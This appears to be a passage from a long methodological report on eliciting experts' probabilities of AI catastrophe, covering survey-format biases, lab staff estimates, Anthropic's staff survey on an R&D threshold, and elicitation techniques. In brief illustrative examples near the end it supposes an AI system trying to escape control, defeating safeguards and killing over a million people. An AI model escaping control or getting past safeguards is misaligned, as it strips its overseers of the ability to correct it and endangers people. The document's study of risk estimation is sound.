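Researchers' forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone depend heavily on whether the survey asks them for years or for probabilities. AI Impacts gives a random half of its sample the fixed-probabilities version, which asks in how many years the milestone will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gets the fixed-years version, which asks how likely the milestone is to have been reached by three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves.

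A person with settled beliefs should produce the same curve in both versions. In an invented example, a researcher who gets the fixed-probabilities version answers 5, 17 and 50 years. Joining her points with straight lines gives the middle column of the table. The right-hand column shows what she might say in the fixed-years version if she answered like a typical respondent to that version.

| Years from now | Probability implied by her dates | Probability she states directly |
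|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 20% |
| 20 | 54% | 36% |
| 50 | 90% | 66% |

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the estimated chance of high-level machine intelligence reached 50% after 17 years when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, but after 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities. The fixed-years version had also produced later dates in the team's earlier surveys. The researchers don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

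If the 17-year answers to the fixed-probabilities version reflect what people believe, partition dependence doesn't explain why the fixed-years version gives 34 years. The three dates in the fixed-years version divide the future into four periods, and an equal split would put 25% in each, so the probability would reach 50% after 20 years. Someone who expected the milestone in 17 years might drift toward 20, but not past it to 34. If people believe in a date later than 34 years, a pull toward an equal split could have made the fixed-years answers too early, and the fixed-probabilities answers would be even further off.

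A question about the probability of extinction by 2100 is a fixed-years question. A survey could instead ask by what year the chance of extinction will reach 5%, and allow "never" as an answer. If the format affected answers about extinction the way it affects answers about milestones, the fixed-years question would produce lower probabilities. This is one reason not to assume that every flaw in these surveys inflates the estimated risk.

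AI Impacts finds an even larger gap when it asks about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines should be able to do every occupation at about the same time as every task, or sooner. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098, so the gap shrank from 69 years to 56.

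Some of the gap may come from the surrounding questions. Before answering the occupations version, participants estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the tasks version told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some participants thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both versions asked only about feasibility.

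### Five levels of severity in the MIT study

In late 2025, two groups at MIT surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts spread their probability for the next five years over a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The published probabilities are averages of these distributions.

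On the scale, "substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as a global collapse of democracy.

With five levels, an equal split would put 20% on "catastrophic". The experts' averages for some of the gravest risks were close to 20% when they assumed that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices. The table combines figures from Saeri and colleagues and NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. The last column shows what the experts' beliefs would have been if they had answered with a k of 0.25, an illustrative value.

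| Risk | Stated probability of catastrophe | Belief if k were 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 21.3% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 17.3% |
| Competitive race between developers | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| False information | 12.8% | 10.4% |

Experts who had thought hard about each risk could have given the same answers, so the closeness to 20% doesn't show that the scale caused them. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities also runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. The full distribution wasn't an equal split, which would give an average severity of 3, while the average for dangerous capabilities was 3.49.

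Partition dependence would also have the least effect on the risks closest to 20%. It would matter more for the finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. With a k of 0.25, a stated 10% would correspond to a belief of 6.7%, and every risk with a stated probability between 10% and 12.5% would fall below 10%. The experts also put all 24 risks above 5% in a scenario with pragmatic safety measures, and someone with that k would state 5% for a risk she believed had zero probability. The published averages aren't enough to determine whether k was 0.25 or 0.

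The Delphi method might not remove such a bias. Discussion can correct an expert who has misunderstood a definition, but if all the experts' answers have shifted toward 20%, comparing them may not reveal the error.

Experts apparently did struggle with the scale on one topic, risks to the welfare of AI systems. None of the scale's areas of harm covered AI systems, so the instructions were to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgement about the risk. Such respondents seem especially likely to spread their probability evenly.

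Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. They also note that the levels may not match across types of harm. Permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, yet the scale counts both it and one million deaths as catastrophic. Two experts could therefore both answer 20% when one mainly expects a $100 billion loss and the other a million deaths.

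Readers may want a single probability of catastrophe by 2030, which is hard to derive from estimates for 24 separate topics. If the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance each and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But the topics overlap, and a weapon designed by AI could count under both of the first two risks in the table, so the combined chance could be much lower, though not below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Asking the panel directly for the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 would show whether its answers on the separate topics are consistent with its overall estimate.

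### A share of panelists reported as a probability

FRI asked its panel of AI experts about three scenarios for AI by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. The moderate scenario lies between them. According to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

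FRI asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The 23% was therefore an expected share of votes, which can differ greatly from the probability of the event people are voting on.

Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't, because they are easily impressed or read the description loosely. The share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. A colleague who expects almost everyone on the panel to judge the progress correctly could give nearly the same answer while believing that the chance is 23%.

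Even for a given belief, the best answer depends on the scoring rule. FRI scores these predictions by squared error, so a forecaster does best by stating the expected (mean) share. Under absolute error, the first expert should answer 15%, because she is 90% sure that the share will be 15%.

Probably few panelists made such calculations. The question came with several pages of scenario descriptions, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave the probability of rapid progress while others predicted a share, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

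After a reader noticed the discrepancy, FRI corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but it still doesn't give the probability that most readers wanted to know.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had a good reason for its unusual question, which asked forecasters to predict how its panel would vote in 2030. People may still disagree then about how fast AI has progressed, but the panel's votes can be counted, so the forecasts can be scored. FRI could have asked for both the probability of a scenario and its expected share of the votes. In spring 2026, it asked its panel about timelines for the rapid scenario, which comes closer to asking about the event itself.

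The choice of scenarios can also influence the answers. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. A panelist who expected less than that had no category that fit her view, and could reasonably have inferred from the list that the organisers considered such robots a cautious forecast. Choosing a scenario as the "best match" is also a weaker claim than the original summary suggested, because someone can consider the rapid scenario the closest of the three without expecting AI to write prize-worthy novels.

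### Do the questions presuppose the threat?

Some AI researchers see a more fundamental problem with the AI Impacts surveys than their categories or definitions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to questions that ask people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering.

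Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She didn't claim that such a survey should displace research on other harms. She answered suspicions about her organisation's funding from the effective altruism movement by pointing out that she had written an extensive set of counterarguments to the case that AI will cause extinction.

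Dietterich is right that the five-outcome question assumes such machines will exist. A researcher who thinks there is only a 50% chance they ever will, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, must answer 10%, although her overall probability is about 5%. But the direct extinction questions don't make this assumption and their means were higher, so it can't be responsible for the figures that made headlines.

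It is harder to rule out that mentioning extinction makes it seem more plausible, because every version of the questions mentions it. By contrast, Portfolio describes another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The two results are compatible, since someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, but either result alone would give a misleading picture of how researchers think about AI.

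Specifying a mechanism in the question, as van Erven would like, might distort the answers in a new way. Respondents gave higher estimates to the question that named a cause, the inability to control AI, than to the general question. With a fuller description, respondents would know more precisely what to estimate, but they would also have a more vivid scenario to imagine.

AI Impacts reports that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from committed worriers volunteering in large numbers. It is weaker evidence that the 5% is a considered belief, because these respondents may have picked a number that sounded suitably small, which would fit Dietterich's remark about careful analysis.

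Other sceptics may also have refused to take part, as he did, but it is unclear how many. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Those who read the first few pages and left without answering are harder to account for. A very small informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions.

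Suppose that figure is right, that all of those people consider the risk negligible, and that the other non-respondents were just busy. With a response rate of 15%, the objectors would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. The median for the whole group would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which was still 5%. But if about 16% of non-respondents were such objectors, rather than 10%, the median on the five-outcome question would fall below 5%, and the poll was too small to rule that out.

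This calculation covers only the people AI Impacts invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the survey for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences, whose participants might have answered differently. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

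## Risk estimates from staff of AI laboratories

The people who build the most advanced AI systems ought to know a lot about the risk, but nobody appears to have published a representative survey of their estimates of the probability of extinction. The evidence about their views consists of a small survey from 2021, posts and interviews, and company questionnaires about whether a model can do a researcher's job.

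### The 2021 survey

In May 2021, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, two academic centres and the funder Open Philanthropy. Of those contacted, 44 replied.

Both questions asked how likely the future was to be worth "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the median answer was 20%, with a mean of about 30%. The second gave it as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", and the median was 30%, with a mean of about 40%.

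These estimates include outcomes in which humanity survives but loses most of what it might have achieved, so they aren't probabilities of extinction. Respondents also read the questions in different ways. One who answered 50% to the second question added that the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. The narrower reading cuts the odds almost sixfold, although the person's beliefs are the same.

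Answers to the second question varied widely by employer:

| Affiliation | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Any named organisation except MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| None given | 45% | 35% |

No respondent listed DeepMind as their affiliation, though some of the 17 who listed none may have worked there. The OpenAI figures are also uncertain. A contact posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel and asked for replies only from people who fitted the description, so the number of OpenAI staff invited is a guess.

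The survey's author worried that a recent forum discussion had anchored some respondents, and that others might have wanted to please someone known to consider the risk high. Even so, high estimates were less common than the author had predicted. The author had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations to assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the first question, but only 11 of 19 (58%) did.

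Another survey of AI risk researchers from about the same time, with 75 respondents, found a mean probability of 23% and a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Its definition included deliberate misuse, so the answers should have been higher than those to the MIRI employee's second question, but they were lower. One possible reason is that respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

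The samples also differed. The second survey didn't go to OpenAI or DeepMind, and only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in the first. But removing the five MIRI respondents would lower the first survey's mean only from 40% to about 35%. The rest of the gap could come from the answer list, the wording or other differences between the samples, none of which was randomised.

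### What laboratory researchers said in September 2026

Public statements name the speaker but often leave out the probability, the event or the date. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, posted his own estimate. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes it in full. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, gave no number, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. The table also includes two older estimates by company heads that Scribner (2026) repeated that week in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

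| Speaker | Probability | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI "could kill all humans" | "within the next decade" |
| Marks | None | AI "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | "in the next few years" |
| Coxon | None | AI "could kill us all" | "by the end of the decade" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None |
| Elon Musk, xAI | About 20% | "Doom" | None |

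Hubinger's "over 10%" is a lower bound, consistent with a belief of 11% or of 60%, whose odds differ by a factor of 12. An analyst who records it as 10% is using a number that Hubinger ruled out. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, also gives the figure as 10%. The article's summary adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in Hubinger's post. If safeguards are likely, a 10% risk without them could mean a much smaller overall risk.

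The word "could" also makes the estimate ambiguous. Hubinger presumably meant the chance that AI will kill everyone, but the literal meaning is the chance that AI will be able to, which can't be lower and might be much higher.

Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, whereas Coxon's ends around 2030. Someone who gave extinction a 10% chance over ten years and thought the annual risk was constant would put the chance by the end of 2030 at only about 4%. Researchers who expect a sudden jump in capabilities wouldn't spread the risk evenly, so this conversion can't be applied to Hubinger's figure without asking him how he spreads it.

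Coxon and Hubinger were both talking about future systems. Coxon told CNN there is no risk of extinction right now, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Hubinger called the risk from current models "low" and said he was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. His estimate therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's August risk assessment, which also used the word "low" but covered the company's models at the time.

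Other warnings that week included no number. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Readers could take "meaningful" to mean 1% or 30%.

### When a company surveys its own staff

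AI companies also ask employees about dangerous capabilities. Since at least Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has included a staff survey in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

The survey on Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, helped Anthropic decide whether the model had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule out that capability, so Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and on the survey, which covered 16 staff.

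The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in the respondent's own field. Eleven people said this was unlikely even after three months of improvements to the tools and software around the model. Three said it was likely with such improvements, and two said it was already possible.

Several of the last five had given other answers that conflicted with their answer about the threshold. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

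METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this result:

- One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up, so "none of the 16" was inaccurate.
- The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".
- The questionnaire told staff that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and its key table asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
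- Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk.

The second problem matters most for anyone trying to estimate a probability. The 11 people who chose the lowest answer might all have believed 1% or all have believed 45%. The survey therefore measured how many people put the chance below one half, but it can't reveal compression because it didn't distinguish small probabilities from moderate ones. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

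Following up only with people who gave one of the answers can bias a result even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose 20 of 100 employees believe that a model meets a threshold, 80 believe that it doesn't, and a tenth of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey records 26 yes answers, eight of them mistaken. If the company questions only those 26 people, it corrects the eight mistakes and reports 18, but misses the two believers who said no by mistake. The follow-up brings the result closer to the true count of 20 but leaves it slightly too low. Questioning all 100 employees would give the right count.

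METR had only summaries of the actual follow-ups and saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard. It agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and months of public use. The survey alone was too small to be strong evidence. Even if none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks a model meets the threshold, up to 17% of the whole staff could think so (the 95% upper bound).

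In the next survey, on Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it didn't talk to them. It called the results consistent with the model not being a replacement. The blogger Zvi objects in *Claude Mythos The System Card* that this is the wrong test, because such results can still leave open the possibility that the model is a replacement.

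One in 18, or about 6%, is a share of respondents, not a probability. The question was also about replacing researchers rather than catastrophe. A model could do so without causing any harm, and METR points out that a model could speed up AI development dangerously without fully replacing anyone.

### Selection, knowledge and motives

If a laboratory researcher publicly puts the risk of extinction at 10%, her actual belief could be lower, the same or higher. If she compresses her answers with a slope γ of 0.5 and a crossover point of 50%, she believes the risk is about 1.2%. She may also believe it is exactly 10%. Or she may believe it is 25% and have stated a lower number to sound reasonable, in which case an analyst who corrected for compression would estimate her belief at about a twentieth of its true value.

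Selection can change a group's average even if every member reports her belief accurately. If half the people qualified to work at a laboratory put the risk at 2% and half put it at 20%, their average is 11%. If the worried half are three times as likely to take the job, the average among staff is 15.5%. If they are only a third as likely to take it, the average is 6.5%. Both effects are plausible, since some people join a laboratory to make AI safer and others, like Coxon, leave because they think it is too dangerous. Differences in the kind of people each attracted probably account for much of the gap between MIRI and OpenAI in 2021.

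Anthropic's surveys of its staff may show a selection effect. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 increased their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic describes these estimates as more modest than those from earlier surveys, which focused on the heaviest users. The newer model was presumably at least as useful, so the drop most likely came from the change in sample. A sample of heavy users is less representative but better informed, since, as Anthropic also notes, people with little experience of a model can hardly have an informed opinion of it.

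Inside knowledge is the only explanation for high staff estimates that would make them more trustworthy than other people's. Employees use models months before the public does and know about failures that their company hasn't published. If this knowledge is why their estimates are high, an outsider who lowers them to correct for bias discards the most useful evidence they contain.

Marks wrote that at Anthropic, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but he gave no figures. If he is right, the pattern could have several explanations. Senior staff may know more, or they may have joined early because they were already worried. The company may promote people who share its leaders' views. Senior staff may also have heard the same few risk estimates more often.

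Well-known estimates of AI risk are easy to find, and several are close together. Amodei has given 10–25%, Musk 20% and Hinton, recently, 10–20%, while the latest AI Impacts median was 10%. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". A researcher with only a gut feeling may settle on a figure that respected colleagues have used. If ten people do this, their agreement is hardly stronger evidence than one person's estimate.

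Publicity could push estimates in either direction. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, which would make public estimates too low. A researcher who discussed the 2021 results described a similar habit of giving lower probabilities than usual for the arrival of transformative AI when high ones might put listeners off. By contrast, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to list their shares.

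Hall's suggestion fits claims that AI will be extremely powerful better than it fits some of Hubinger's other statements. Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one, which seems unlikely to appeal to investors. But a company can benefit from a reputation for candour, so this doesn't rule out Hall's suggestion.

An employer's interests may favour low answers in staff surveys. Respondents in the Opus 4.6 survey knew that the result would help decide whether the model had crossed a threshold. Employees who wanted to release it without extra requirements had a reason to say no, and those who wanted stricter safeguards had a reason to say yes. If a survey records only the answers, readers can't separate these motives from honest judgements about the model.

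### How to tell the explanations apart

An independent organisation could test these explanations by privately surveying staff of several laboratories every few months. Each time, it would ask for the probability of extinction by a fixed date and for forecasts on a few dozen questions that resolve within a year. It would exclude questions whose outcomes staff could decide, such as their own company's release dates. The organisation would also randomly vary the answer format, the information shown beforehand and who would see the answers. Repeating the questions would show how much of the spread in answers is noise.

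| Explanation | What the results should show |
|---|---|
| Compression | On scored questions, unlikely events happen less often than staff say, and likely events more often |
| Answer format | Percentages and 1-in-X answers give different probabilities |
| Selection | Recruits differ from other qualified people before their first day, or leavers differ from those who stay |
| Inside knowledge | Estimates change after staff use an unreleased model, and staff forecast better than outsiders |
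| Shared numbers | People who have just read Amodei's estimate answer closer to 10–25% |
| Publicity | People who expect their names to appear give different answers |
| Employer's interests | Answers change when the employer will use them in a release decision |

A survey would need only a few hundred researchers to test whether answering under their own names changes their estimates. Suppose their answers have a standard deviation of 2 in natural log odds, so that about two thirds fall between 1.5% and 45% if the centre is 10%. With 100 people answering anonymously and 100 under their own names, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/100), or 0.28. If using their names lowered the typical answer from 25% to 10%, the shift would be 1.1, almost four standard errors, and the survey would very probably detect it.

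The scored questions could show how well staff forecast benchmark results or security incidents, but staff who are well calibrated on those questions may not be well calibrated on extinction. The random comparisons avoid this limitation because they can include the extinction question itself. If the same staff give 10% under their own names and 25% in private, publicity is affecting their estimate, whatever the true risk is.

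## Elicitation methods that reduce distortion

Randomly varying the answer formats in a survey of laboratory staff could detect distortion but would not prevent it. Psychologists and risk analysts have developed many elicitation methods to prevent distortion, mostly outside AI. Each method targets particular errors, and most take more of the experts' time than a form that asks for a single percentage.

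### Visual and logarithmic scales

Having respondents mark a probability on a line from 0 to 100% should reduce the surplus of answers at 50%, because the line draws their attention away from the phrase "fifty-fifty". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, tested this on 5,366 Dutch adults, who answered 18 questions, mostly about health risks such as catching flu. Respondents were randomly assigned to type a number, click on a line, or click on a line and then choose a point on an enlarged section covering half a percentage point on either side of the click.

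| Way of answering | Answers at 0, 50 or 100% | The same, after rounding to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Typed number | 31% | 32% |
| Line | 5% | 15% |
| Line with magnifier | 5% | 20% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, because the lines recorded answers to two decimal places even when a respondent was only aiming for the middle. Answers on a line correlated with people's age, illnesses and flu shots at least as well as typed answers did, so the extra detail wasn't just noise. Respondents rated the survey with the plain line slightly higher than the one with the magnifier, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend the plain line.

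Average answers didn't differ systematically between formats, so marking answers on a line can remove the cluster at 50% but still leave the compression. A plain line is also too coarse to distinguish 0.01% from zero.

An enlarged scale for the range from 0 to 1% would let experts distinguish between very small probabilities. Critics of an early version objected that it encouraged low answers. A later version avoids this by enlarging the range only for people who have already answered below 1%. In a 2011 experiment that Bruine de Bruin and Carman describe, this extra step reduced the number of zeros and produced answers that better predicted people's attitudes and behaviour. It takes one more click, but it can't help someone who believes the probability is 0.01% and has already answered 3%.

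On a logarithmic scale, every factor of ten has the same length. On a 12-centimetre line from one in a million to 100%, each factor of ten takes up two centimetres, so misplacing a mark by one millimetre changes any answer by about 12% of its value. On a linear scale of the same length, that error is 0.8 percentage points, which hardly matters at 50% but can turn 0.01% into 0.8%.

A logarithmic line might also bias answers, by pulling them toward its midpoint. That midpoint is 0.1%, so someone who starts in the middle and moves too little would understate a belief of 5%. If the line began at 1 in 100 million, its midpoint would be 0.01%. A survey team could measure this bias by randomly splitting its sample between two lines with different lower ends.

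Comparing extinction with reference events targets the same weakness, people's poor sense of the size of small probabilities. A facilitator asks whether extinction is more or less likely than an event of known probability, then moves to a rarer or more common event. Three comparisons place an answer in one of eight intervals. The method relies on ranking, and in the studies of causes of death, people ranked risks much better than they estimated their size. But the reference events may act as anchors, and FRI's 1-in-X survey couldn't separate the effect of the events from the effect of the 1-in-X format. It is therefore safer to show the events only after respondents have given a first answer.

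### Words and numbers on one scale

Some experts find it hard to express what they know as a number. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes an effort to get about a thousand probabilities from two oncologists for a computer model of cancer of the oesophagus. The researchers tried standard methods, on and off, for over a year without success. A line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1 gave the doctors few reference points, and when they marked several probabilities on it, they tended to space the marks attractively. They also found it almost impossible to picture 100 patients with the same rare combination of features. AI researchers may have similar trouble picturing 100 possible futures.

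The scale that finally worked had seven phrases next to its numbers: certain (100%), probable (85%), expected (75%), fifty-fifty (50%), uncertain (25%), improbable (15%) and impossible (0%). Other people had ranked and compared the phrases beforehand to determine their positions. Beside each scale, the doctors read a short description of a patient in ordinary language. They gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour and finished in two months of fortnightly interviews, though the interviewers spent about ten hours preparing for each interview.

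The doctors said that the less sure they were, the more they thought in words. They also took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, not 15%. This difference would have caused an error if they could only answer in words, but the numbers let them mark what they meant.

The resulting model identified the recorded cancer stage in 61% of 155 patients, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether another scale would have done worse. The scale also has very little room near 0% and 100%. The oncologists never wanted to give probabilities that extreme, but many AI researchers would.

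### Comparing a bet with a lottery

Lottery comparisons are meant to infer a belief from choices without distortion from probability weighting or risk aversion. A facilitator offers a researcher a choice between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if an AI system passes a certain test by December, and the second if a spinning wheel stops in a shaded area covering 10% of the wheel. If she prefers the first, the facilitator enlarges the shaded area until she no longer cares which bet she gets. The percentage of the wheel shaded at that point is her probability that the system will pass.

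When an expert chooses between a bet on an AI outcome and a lottery with known odds, the prize is the same for both. In theory she also weights the two probabilities in the same way, so her attitude to risk should cancel out. Heath and Tversky found that people can prefer to bet on their own field, and that preference would still affect her choice.

The two oncologists often found the lotteries hard to imagine because they involved rare or unethical situations. The comparisons also took so long that van der Gaag and colleagues considered them infeasible for thousands of probabilities. There could be enough time for them in a survey with one or two questions.

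But the bet does not work for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize for predicting it. The researcher would therefore prefer to bet on any wheel, however small its shaded area, and the facilitator would conclude that she thinks extinction is impossible.

Betting on survival doesn't reveal an expert's probability of it either. If her probability of survival is S, the survival bet gives her a chance S of winning money she can spend. A wheel with a fraction p of its area shaded gives her only a chance p × S, because she must both win and survive. She would therefore prefer the survival bet until the wheel was completely shaded, even if S were only 50%. Researchers can still use lottery comparisons for events that would leave the winner alive, such as an AI system escaping from its developer's computers.

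### Quantiles and whole distributions

A single best guess hides how uncertain an expert is. When estimating a quantity, such as a year or a number of deaths, she can instead give several quantiles, which are values she thinks the truth has a stated chance of falling below. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which 22 ice-sheet experts gave their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for contributions to sea-level rise. In a survey on AI, if a researcher's 95% quantile for deaths from AI by 2040 is one million, she has given a 5% chance to more deaths than that, without being asked for the probability of a catastrophe.

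Hemming, Burgman and colleagues warn in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that many experts find fixed quantiles difficult, particularly when they answer remotely. A probability of extinction would also depend on the part of the distribution well beyond the 95% quantile, so respondents would need further questions about that part.

Asking for more than one number can also reveal what a "best guess" means. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cite evidence that experts tend to report the most likely value rather than the average. For quantities, they use a distribution whose mean is

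mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

A researcher might give 0.1% as the lowest value for her probability of catastrophe, 1% as the most likely and 20% as the highest. If the same formula held, her mean would be 4.0%, but a survey that asked only for her best guess would record 1%. The mean depends heavily on the highest value, since changing it to 40% would raise the mean to 7.4%.

### Practice with feedback

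Calibration training takes a few hours. A trainee states probabilities for several dozen questions with known answers, sees how often she was right at each probability level, and tries again with new questions. The evidence that this would improve estimates of extinction risk is weak. In Ota and Maloney's experiment, people who saw results after every judgement still overestimated small probabilities. Rare events also provide little feedback, since checking the 1% level alone takes about 300 questions.

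*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines simple calibration exercises with forecasting advice and has superforecasters question the experts' reasoning, so the effect of the exercises alone is unknown.

### Breaking an event into conditional steps

Decomposition replaces one very small probability with several larger ones that people may judge better. The expert estimates the chance of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and an analyst multiplies the estimates.

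The table uses an invented scenario in which an AI system kills more than a million people by 2040. It compares the correct probabilities with those an expert would state if she compressed the probability of every step with a slope γ of 0.7 and a crossover point of 50%.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Correct | Stated | Stated ÷ correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build a system that could do it | 60% | 57% | 0.95 |
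| The system tries to escape control | 10% | 17.7% | 1.8 |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 20% | 27.5% | 1.4 |
| It kills more than a million people | 5% | 11.3% | 2.3 |
| All four steps | 0.06% | 0.31% | 5.2 |

Each step is off by a factor of at most 2.3, but the errors multiply, so the product is five times too high. Decomposition still helps in this case, because judging the whole event at once would give 0.55%, about nine times too high.

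Breaking an event into a long chain of likely steps can instead make the estimate too low. If a catastrophe requires ten steps with a 90% chance each, its probability is 35%. The same expert would state 82% for each step, which gives a product of only 14%. She would state 39% if she judged the event directly, so decomposition makes her estimate much worse. An analyst could also lower the result deliberately by dividing a likely step into more parts. It is better to merge steps that are almost certain.

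Experts also have to estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened. Two safeguards might each fail 10% of the time, but an AI system that gets past the first might get past the second 60% of the time. The chance that both fail is then 6%, but an expert who ignored this dependence would multiply 10% by 10% and get 1%.

Each chain describes only one route to disaster. The chance that at least one of two independent routes, A and B, leads to disaster is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). Listing more routes can inflate the total because people tend to give every listed item some probability, an effect of partition dependence. Murray and colleagues use decomposition in their cyber-risk models but don't test whether it is more accurate than asking experts for the whole risk at once.

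### The IDEA protocol
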